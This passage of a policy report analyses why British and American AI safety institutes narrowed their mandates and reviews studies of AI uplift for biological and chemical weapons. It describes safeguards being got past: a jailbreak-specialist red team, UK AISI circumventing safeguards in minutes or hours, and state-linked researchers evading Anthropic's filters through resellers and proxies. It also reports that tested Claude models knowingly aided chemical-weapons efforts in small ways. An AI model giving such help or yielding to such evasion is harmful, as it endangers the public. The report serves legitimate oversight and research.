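| Canada | Stayed broad | Kept its name; joined UK AISI in starting the alignment fund |
| EU AI Office | Stayed broad | Enforces the AI Act, which covers discrimination as well as dangerous models |
| India | Began broad | Founded in January 2025, with projects on bias, deepfakes and privacy |
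| Australia | Began broad | Announced in November 2025 as an AI Safety Institute, to study both risky capabilities and harms to people |

Japan is the clearest case of a government adding security work without dropping anything. A Japanese Cabinet Office draft of April 2026 says that, for lack of staff and money, the institute had only produced guides for companies and had not analysed national security questions such as hidden backdoors. A roadmap to the 2028 financial year includes tests of whether AI models help people make chemical and biological weapons, as well as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute wanted other ministries to lend it 13 officials, of whom three would work on security and five on matters such as safety guidelines for health care, robotics, finance and education. It would also support government investigations into discrimination in hiring and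 schooling.

In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), adopted in July 2026, the government asked the Japan AI Safety Institute to evaluate frontier models to help deter threats to national security. That month, the institute still listed social impact within its scope, and its security team was one of three (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

South Korea wrote its institute into law. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act is still headed "AI Safety Institute" in the January 2026 version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the institute's job as research on AI safety risks and cooperation. The institute's work is harder to judge because it had kept its safety evaluations private since 2024, but 이 (2026) reported in June, in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, that it would gradually publish them.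 That month the institute also agreed to work with OpenAI on the safety of AI in high-risk fields, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*.

South Korea has few people for this work. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) counted six technical evaluators there, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure probably covers the whole staff, since Japan's Cabinet Office counted about 200 people in Britain but only 90 specialists, which is still far more than South Korea has.

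The EU's AI Office has the broadest legal remit of the ten. But the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 names only four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are mostly security risks, and they are close to what UK AISI works on.

An institute's name is weak evidence for the same reason. The institutes in Singapore, Canada and Australia could have moved most of their staff to security work without changing their names. Japan's Cabinet Office grouped Singapore and Canada with South Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and research communities. This suggests that the institutes in Singapore and Canada have not made that move, but the Cabinet Office gave the group only a single line on one slide.

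On the available evidence, two of the ten institutes narrowed their mandates, one began with a security element, and the rest stayed broad or started broad, so it is an overstatement to say that many narrowed. But American developers have mainly given their unreleased models to the two that did, and Britain's institute is much larger than Japan's or South Korea's. The choices of these two therefore determine much of what any government learns about a frontier model before its public release.

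### The loss of a public examiner

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected as soon as Kyle announced the change. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, told Meyer that AI can worsen social and political prejudice and cause people "concrete harm". Birtwistle took the announcement as a sign that this was no longer a government priority, and warned that many of the harms ministers had promised to tackle through the government's institute could go unaddressed. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply when the article appeared.

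Kyle answered ten days later, in the letter to Onwurah. He said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that an AI system does what its supplier claims. Both programmes are useful, but as Kyle described them, neither has a government team testing frontier models for bias, and he named nobody else who would do so. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act against an employer whose software discriminates, but they deal with particular uses of AI and do not test models before release.

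How much Britain lost depends on what such tests could have achieved. A general-purpose model's answers only partly show how a hiring tool built on it will treat applicants, because the employer's data and instructions also matter. Academics can also test a released model for bias without secret knowledge. But a government tester with early access can report a problem while the developer can still retrain the model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Academics usually come too late for that, and a company can ignore them more easily than it can ignore a government. Birtwistle's objection therefore holds for bias and discrimination, but it has proved less true of manipulation, political misinformation and effects on work, which UK AISI has continued to study.

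It has more force in the United States. Lutnick gave no reply like Kyle's and did not name another body to write the guidance on discrimination that US AISI was supposed to produce. By July, NIST, the natural candidate, had instructions to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI guide.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also criticised the British change, but its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was worried about the new partnership with the defence laboratory rather than about bias. Armed forces were starting to use frontier models that attackers could break into or extract sensitive data from, and Khlaaf feared that these models would be approved before they were ready, after only "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security. Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. UK AISI could hardly provide this, because it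 depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

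## Why the mandates narrowed

Testing at the British and American institutes had moved toward security by autumn 2024, while Biden was still in office, but their governments removed bias and discrimination from the mandates only in 2025. An explanation should account for both changes and for why the other eight bodies in the comparison dropped nothing.

Six explanations compete, and they lead to different expectations.

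| Explanation | When the change should come | What institutes should drop | Which countries should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new US administration, and Britain's wish to stay close to it | After January 2025 | Whatever Washington dislikes | The United States, then its close allies |
| The belief that work on bias and misinformation is censorship | When politicians who hold it take office | Bias, misinformation, labels on AI-made content | The countries those politicians govern |
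| Growth policy and the courting of AI companies | When a government starts courting them | Whatever burdens companies, including tests before release | Nearly all |
| Growing evidence of dangerous capabilities | After worrying test results | Nothing, unless staff or money are short | All that take the results seriously |
| Governments' advantage in secret weapons knowledge | At the start, or when security agencies join | Work that outsiders can do equally well | States with weapons laboratories |
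| Institutional survival | When an institute faces cuts | Whatever is hardest to defend politically | Those whose institutes are in danger |

### The Paris summit and the new administration

The change of administration explains the timing of the American shift well, since Lutnick rewrote the institute's mandate in the first months of Trump's term. The British shift is harder to explain, because the Labour government had been in office since July 2024 and renamed its institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one.

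The case for American influence on Britain starts with the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit that brought participants from more than 100 countries to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) gives priority to wider access to AI, ethical and open systems, jobs, the environment and international governance. One short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" praises the earlier summits and promises more work on risks to "information integrity". The declaration does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or national security.

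On the second day, Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes this passage with approval. Vance also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that the Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, included but many reports left out.

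About 60 governments and international bodies, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States gave no formal reasons, and the Law Gazette judged that the two countries apparently had contrary motives. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. The British government complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons in a letter five months later. The complaint about security is accurate, since the text does not address the subject. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international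 AI declaration*, a spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest."

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, and Axios (2025) already had the news from its sources on the 13th. Three days is hardly long enough to plan a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and negotiate an agreement with Anthropic, so the change was probably under way before Vance spoke. That does not rule out American influence, because Trump's views on AI regulation were already well known.

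The change seemed to Meyer to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, also described British policy as aligning with American priorities, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. Neither had a document or witness to confirm the motive. The nearest thing to direct evidence concerns a different decision. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* relays a Guardian report in which anonymous Labour sources said ministers were delaying an AI bill to please the Trump administration. If ministers would delay a law for that reason, they might well have changed an institute's mandate for it too.

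Of the ten governments and bodies compared earlier, eight signed in Paris, and the two that refused are the two that narrowed their institutes' mandates. But Britain and the United States also share intelligence, have nuclear weapons and test unreleased models together, so the match has other possible explanations. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia are close American allies too, yet they did not follow the United States. Britain may have had more to lose by not following, because its institute's main work depends on access to American companies' models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress.

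American influence probably contributed to the British shift, particularly its timing, but it cannot explain the whole mandate. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". A minister trying to please Vance would be unlikely to emphasise that risk that week.

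### The charge of censorship

In the United States, almost every deletion matches part of the charge of censorship. In late January 2025 a Trump executive order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March NIST issued new terms for outside scientists who worked with the institute. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected, and it asked the scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling AI-made material. Smith (2025) noted in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* that the new terms echoed the January order.

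Suspicion of anything connected with misinformation easily explains why NIST deleted content labels from the terms it offered to outside partners. A wish to concentrate on security cannot explain the deletion, because labels have little to do with weapons and the partners' work used few of the institute's resources.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a common belief among Republicans that "safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Kraus concedes that people sometimes use "AI safety" to cover politically divisive subjects such as misinformation and diversity.

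The charge is weak as a description of US AISI, which had no power over companies. The stronger complaint is that somebody must decide which answers count as biased, and officials' politics may affect the decision. But the Trump administration only replaced one contested standard with another when it asked scientists to reduce "ideological bias", which is at least as hard to define as discrimination.

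The explanation fits Britain less well. No British minister called the institute's work censorship. In Munich, Kyle said only that its staff were "not politicians – nor should they be" and that they were not looking into freedom of speech, even though free speech was not among the subjects that Sunak's government had given the institute to evaluate. A reasonable guess is that Kyle had American listeners in mind, since Vance had attacked censorship in Paris that week and was due at the Munich conference himself, as the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) mentioned.

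British ministers do not seem to have shared the American view, since research on misinformation did not end. The press release excluded only "bias or freedom of speech", although Fortune (2025) reported that Britain had explicitly dropped disinformation too. The institute went on to study persuasion and chatbots' effects on voters. Its vocabulary changed more than its research did. Rachovitsa found that its public material had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and no longer referred to "unequal outcomes" or "public accountability".

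### Growth policy and the G7 statement

Both governments said they wanted growth. In January 2025 Britain adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to a ministerial statement to Parliament, it included special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing power by 2030. The British government mentioned growth in the title of its press release on the renaming. In the same release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services and said it wanted similar deals with other leading companies. In Munich, Kyle promised that the institute's tests were neither "a barrier to market access" nor "a blocker to innovation".

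In the United States, Lutnick made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing. In late May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of companies and researchers. The National (2026) reports that NIST said the group would now focus on AI innovation and adoption, citing Trump's AI action plan. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, interpreted the renaming of US AISI as putting speed and competitiveness ahead of long-term risk reduction and public accountability.

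The pursuit of economic growth explains the language of these announcements better than it explains the cuts. Britain's original taskforce was already part of economic policy in April 2023, so the government had the same motive when the mandate was broad. A government eager to please developers would probably also have cut the tests that companies must fit in before a release, but both governments kept them. Anthropic seemed content with that, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the British press release to keep working closely with the institute. No published document shows a company asking either government to stop work on bias.

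France shows how courting AI companies can change a government's policy. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, about 18 months after it had proposed extending the AI Act to cover them. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded between those two dates. One of its co-founders, a former digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the act could kill the company. The reversal came a year before Trump's re-election, so he cannot have caused it. But France was resisting regulation, and most AI safety institutes do not regulate, so a government focused on growth has little reason to restrict what they study.

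Kraus's best evidence for a broad change among democracies comes from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. On 17 June 2025, two weeks after Lutnick's announcement, its leaders met in Canada and issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that does not contain the word "safety". In 2024, G7 ministers had written of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in an action plan on work. The leaders called instead for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" that "promotes our national security" (G7, 2025). They were mainly concerned about the strain on electricity grids and the exclusion of poorer countries.

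The statement shows that leaders well beyond London and Washington had stopped talking about safety, at least in a text that Trump also had to accept. It is weaker evidence of a turn toward security, because it contains almost nothing on the subject apart from the phrase about national security and does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also commits governments to promoting "fairness" when they use AI in public services, although NIST had deleted that word from its terms for scientists three months earlier. Canada, which hosted the summit, endorsed the statement, as did Japan and France, yet none of them cut its institute's mandate. If a single global cause had changed the communiqués, it should have changed those institutes too.

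There was resistance even within the Network. Rachovitsa reports that Britain and the United States proposed renaming the Network and that the proposal failed, although the Network later dropped "safety" from its name. She quotes the director of South Korea's institute: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

### Evidence of danger and secret knowledge

In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle gave a reason unrelated to American politics, a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. In Munich he said that models had in 2024 performed at PhD level for the first time on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested.

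The timing is plausible, since these results came in the year before the renaming. The choice of threats also fits, because both governments concentrated on those where AI may add to an attacker's abilities. Britain's decision to keep loss of control in its institute's mandate makes sense too, because Kyle pointed to early signs of AI agents acting on their own.

None of this explains why bias was removed from the mandate, since a model that gets better at chemistry does not become fairer to job applicants. The argument works only if the institute also had too few people to study both, which is believable for a small team with only a few weeks to examine each new model. A shortage of staff may have forced the institute to drop some work, but it did not have to be the work on bias. On the same day, Kyle gave the British institute new work on crime, which he justified by citing current harms,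 including a $25 million theft by criminals who impersonated officials on a video call. Discrimination by software is also a current harm, as Rachovitsa points out in her criticism of Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks".

Elsewhere, evidence of danger tended to make governments add security work. Japan planned weapons-related tests in 2026 while keeping its work on deepfakes and bias. The G7 leaders also returned to AI risks at Evian, France, in June 2026, after saying nothing about them the previous year. They cited the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models in a request to finance ministers and central bank governors (G7, 2026). Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that they also agreed on common standards for assessing models.

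Governments' special knowledge is a better reason to drop bias in particular. An institute that wants to do what nobody else can will keep the weapons tests, which need secret knowledge, and leave bias to others. Britain's founding paper made the first half of this argument in 2023, and the TRAINS taskforce put it into practice in the United States in November 2024. Both came before the second Trump administration, so it cannot have been the cause. But this does not explain why governments needed to rewrite the mandates in 2025, when the division of labour was already forming without a formal exclusion.

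This account fits the differences between countries fairly well. Of the ten bodies compared, four belong to states with nuclear weapons (Britain, the United States, France and India). Britain and the United States narrowed their institutes' mandates, and France's institute had a security element from the start. India, which began with a broad agenda, is the exception. Four cases are too few to show much, but whether a country has nuclear weapons and the expertise behind them may predict its institute's direction as well as whether it refused to sign the declaration in Paris.

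Secret knowledge explains why institutes should test for weapons, but it explains less of what else they kept or gave up. The British institute still works on persuasion and loss of control itself, although outside researchers can study both and it pays many of them to do so. Lutnick told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations", the kind in which government has the smallest advantage over a private group such as SecureBio.

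### The threat to the American institute

For several weeks in early 2025 it was unclear whether US AISI would exist much longer. On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss its probationary employees, who have little job protection, and that the cuts would gut the institute. Axios (2025) reported the next day that most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was new, and that none had been invited to the Paris summit.

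The institute survived with a new name and a narrower set of tasks. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the outcome in June as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. The order of events is consistent with the idea that security work saved the institute. Few members of Congress would want to defend closing an office that tests whether AI can help people make biological weapons, while guidance on discrimination had powerful opponents by then.

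There is no public evidence, however, that the institute's leaders planned it this way. Biden had ordered the TRAINS taskforce's work before the election, so its start 15 days after Trump won does not show that the institute was preparing for his administration. Lutnick may not have needed persuading either, since he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing, weeks before the reports of layoffs.

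Britain's institute faced no comparable threat, so survival cannot explain its new mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, points out that ministers created the institute without legislation. Kyle could therefore redefine its job in a speech, whereas a South Korean minister who wanted to abolish the general safety role would have to amend a law. The British institute's weak legal basis made the change possible but did not cause it, since Canada and Singapore also set up their institutes by government decision and kept their mandates broad.

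### Was the narrowing wise or political?

One argument for narrowing the mandates is that the harm may be impossible to undo if the institutes miss a model's serious help with a pathogen, whereas others can find a biased answer after release and the developer can retrain the model. Leaving political disputes to others may also help scientists keep the trust of successive governments. Even the Ada Lovelace Institute, which condemned the exclusion of bias, accepted in a statement published by UKAuthority that dealing with national security risks is "an essential duty of any government".

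This argument better justifies giving weapons work priority than banning work on bias. An institute as large as Britain's can spend most of its time on weapons and still have two or three people test for bias. Neither government published an assessment that bias testing was wasteful or that another body would do it better. Critics can add that both governments acted within five months of Trump's inauguration, and that eight other bodies saw no need to do the same. The American administration also attacked fairness by name and then asked for ideological tests of its own.

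The political explanation for why bias disappeared rests on documents in the United States: the January order, NIST's March terms, Lutnick's statement and the July action plan. In Britain, it rests on timing, Kyle's unexpected mention of free speech and anonymous remarks about another policy. British documents give growth and security as the official reasons, though these may not be complete. The earlier move toward weapons and cyber tests needs no political explanation in either country, because it was well advanced before Trump returned to office.

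*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, similarly finds that the British change, the American change and the renaming of the summits had independent causes. It also argues that all three moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. This fairly describes the summits' themes, but the two institutes continued to test for such risks after their mandates narrowed.

Britain may have hoped that a narrower mandate would protect its access to American models, but the interruption of September 2026 showed that this access was not guaranteed to last.

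## What tests show about AI and CBRN threats

When Kyle defended the British institute's new priorities, he cited models that had reached PhD level on chemistry and biology questions. The best models have since gone well past that level in biology. Whether they help anyone make a weapon is harder to determine, and researchers have run only a handful of experiments on it, nearly all about biological weapons. The largest laboratory trial, run in the summer of 2025 with models that are now well out of date, found that AI gave beginners little help, if any, in finishing difficult work.

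### The experiments of 2024

RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the government, ran the best-known early experiment. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 36 people work in small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others could also use one of two chatbots. Experts scored how workable each plan was. On a nine-point scale, the teams with a chatbot averaged 0.22 points lower, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

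The experiment was small, and Mouton and colleagues warned that the result was sensitive to who was in each team. Participants used public versions of the chatbots, which refused some of their requests. The highest-scoring plan came from an extra team that specialised in getting past such refusals. One team is weak evidence, but its score suggests that safeguards, as well as the models' limited knowledge, may have held the other teams back.

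OpenAI published a similar experiment in January 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. But OpenAI had corrected for making many comparisons at once, and Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been significant without the correction. Walsh also asked whether significance was the right standard. An experiment with 100 people can easily miss a moderate gain that may still matter to a government worried about a pandemic.

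### 2025: models overtake experts on paper

In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. The test is closer to laboratory work than a textbook exam is, because experts wrote it about problems that people usually learn to solve on the job, but it doesn't require anyone to carry out their answers.

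Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards within months. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its reason, quoted in Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and it called the step "precautionary and provisional". (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a set of safeguards that Anthropic applies once a model reaches a certain level of danger.) Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, including a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. In March, Anthropic had reported a much smaller gain with an earlier model, and even the best plan in that earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

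OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code by itself. In its safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, the company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached the company's threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Google has been slower to say that its models are close to a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels" for several dangers, including CBRN weapons. In July 2026 Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said that its models had not reached that threshold, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

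| Company | Threshold | What a model can do at that level | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | May 2025: could not rule it out |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | July 2025: no definitive evidence, safeguards applied as a precaution |
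| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level for CBRN | The least that would allow severe harm by a foreseeable route if there were no safeguards | July 2026: not reached |

Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not rule out a danger, while King was addressing whether tests had found one. The same test results could support both statements, so these positions do not show whose models are most dangerous.

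Outsiders could check some companies' judgments far better than others'. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers' flagship models. Anthropic had reported more than ten biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4 in detail, with human scores for comparison, while DeepSeek had published none for R1, an open-weight Chinese model.

UK AISI published its own results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The best models answered questions better than people with doctorates and gave better advice on failed experiments. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for one demanding virology procedure. The institute needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another model released six months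 later, so companies' precautions had made this harder. Seven hours is still not long for a determined attacker with the same skills, though few attackers have them.

### 2026: the same question in a laboratory

Bengio and colleagues, reviewing the science in early February 2026, found that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. They also reported that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools, which work with data such as protein structures and DNA, had any safeguards.

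Two studies that month gave very different impressions of how much AI helps novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and computer tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, and 47 people with technical training mostly did one longer task each. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The sample for the written questions was small, but the gain was large enough to detect. Participants with AI still did worse than the models alone, so they did not make full use of the models' abilities.

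*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly divided into two groups. One had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the skills needed to produce a virus. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

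Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was on a task at which 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through.

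After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI could therefore moderately reduce the chance of success or more than double it, but the effect is probably well below the fourfold gain on written tests.

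### Why written scores and laboratory results differ

Experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test and include the right details in the right vocabulary. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or what to ask next, and beginners also have trouble spotting a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect information on the task that needed the most exact technical information. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones.

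Much laboratory skill is also physical and hard to convey in text. People with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used AI more did no better on the task the researchers analysed most closely, so more practice of the same kind might not have improved their results much.

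A laboratory trial can find these problems because it measures what people complete and records where they get stuck. It also shows how hard the work is without AI, which experts had misjudged. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

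The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Even the few who finished did not show they could do such work from start to finish on their own. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models and tools built around them may help more. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an industry body for AI developers, had seats on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

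### From novices to trained biologists

Companies have since begun to worry about people who already know some biology. Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a written trial with 33 participants, in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the participants' plans was fully workable. AI might help specialists more in the laboratory than it helped the students in Hong's trial, because specialists can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. As of mid-2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial testing this.

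Scores on written tests kept rising, as SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed, but the rise was uneven. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, below the experts' 54%.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, explains that the company had aimed its safeguards at novices because its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. It could no longer give that assurance about its newest models, and it restricted a wide range of biological research questions on the most capable of them. Anthropic reported that its tests could no longer rule out real-world help to experts, much as it had said about novices 16 months earlier. It did not report that a model had passed a test of such help.

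### The misuse cases of September 2026

The same report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before. It did not name the countries, institutions or biological agents involved, and wrote of the researchers that it did "not assert that they intended harm".

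The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute carry out research that would have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to less restrictive models. Claude later helped edit the research group's papers.

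In the second case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about research on a virus with pandemic potential. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters let this work through. It aimed to weaken a virus, but such research also reveals what made the virus strong.

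The last two cases involved toxins, which researchers were studying largely as possible medicines. The filters mostly allowed this work because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons. In one case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. That might point to a secret programme or a scientist protecting unpublished work.

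The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, by the biosecurity specialist Nathan Paxton, describes how Anthropic judged such cases. The company combined technical signs, such as the danger of the pathogen and the strength of the model, with social ones, such as the institution's credibility and attempts to hide a user's identity or location. Some of these signs are weak. Any scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve must hide their location to use Claude, whether they work on vaccines or weapons. Paxton himself thinks that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent.

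Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". His description goes further than Anthropic's, and further than the published evidence allows. A rival government might read the report as an accusation.

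Google's Threat Intelligence Group disclosed a simpler case that month in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one user had tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Such a request leaves little doubt about its purpose. But Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, so the users whom filters are most likely to catch are also those with the least ability to act on the answers.

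Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common misuse is. In a wider search covering 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served harmful ends. Anthropic presents its cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, and does not claim that an AI-assisted attack is imminent. It concludes that developers should offer help with advanced biology only to vetted users. Outsiders cannot check the details, and the company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is still reasonable because three of the five cases got past filters that were working as intended.

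### Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats

There is no public equivalent of Hong's trial for chemical weapons. UK AISI found expert-level performance on both chemistry and biology questions, but such results proved a poor guide to laboratory success. OpenAI puts biology and chemistry under one threshold, and the Future of Life Institute graded companies on the two together. Yet the tests the institute lists for Claude Opus 4 are about viruses, DNA, biology in general or bioweapons, with no mention of chemistry. Companies' precautions on chemical weapons thus appear to rest largely on evidence about biology.

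Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes a more direct finding from Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In some tests in which the models operated a computer, they knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways". The finding concerns the models' willingness to help and does not measure whether that help would have brought anyone closer to a weapon.

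No one seems to have published an uplift study on radiological weapons. Such a study would probably find little uplift, because obtaining the materials is the main obstacle, as it is for a terrorist group that wants a nuclear weapon.

States differ because some have nuclear material or could make it. Governments keep most tests of nuclear knowledge secret, so there is little public evidence, whatever the real risk. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The filter sorted conversations with about 96% accuracy in early tests, but this is little evidence of how much an unfiltered model would help.

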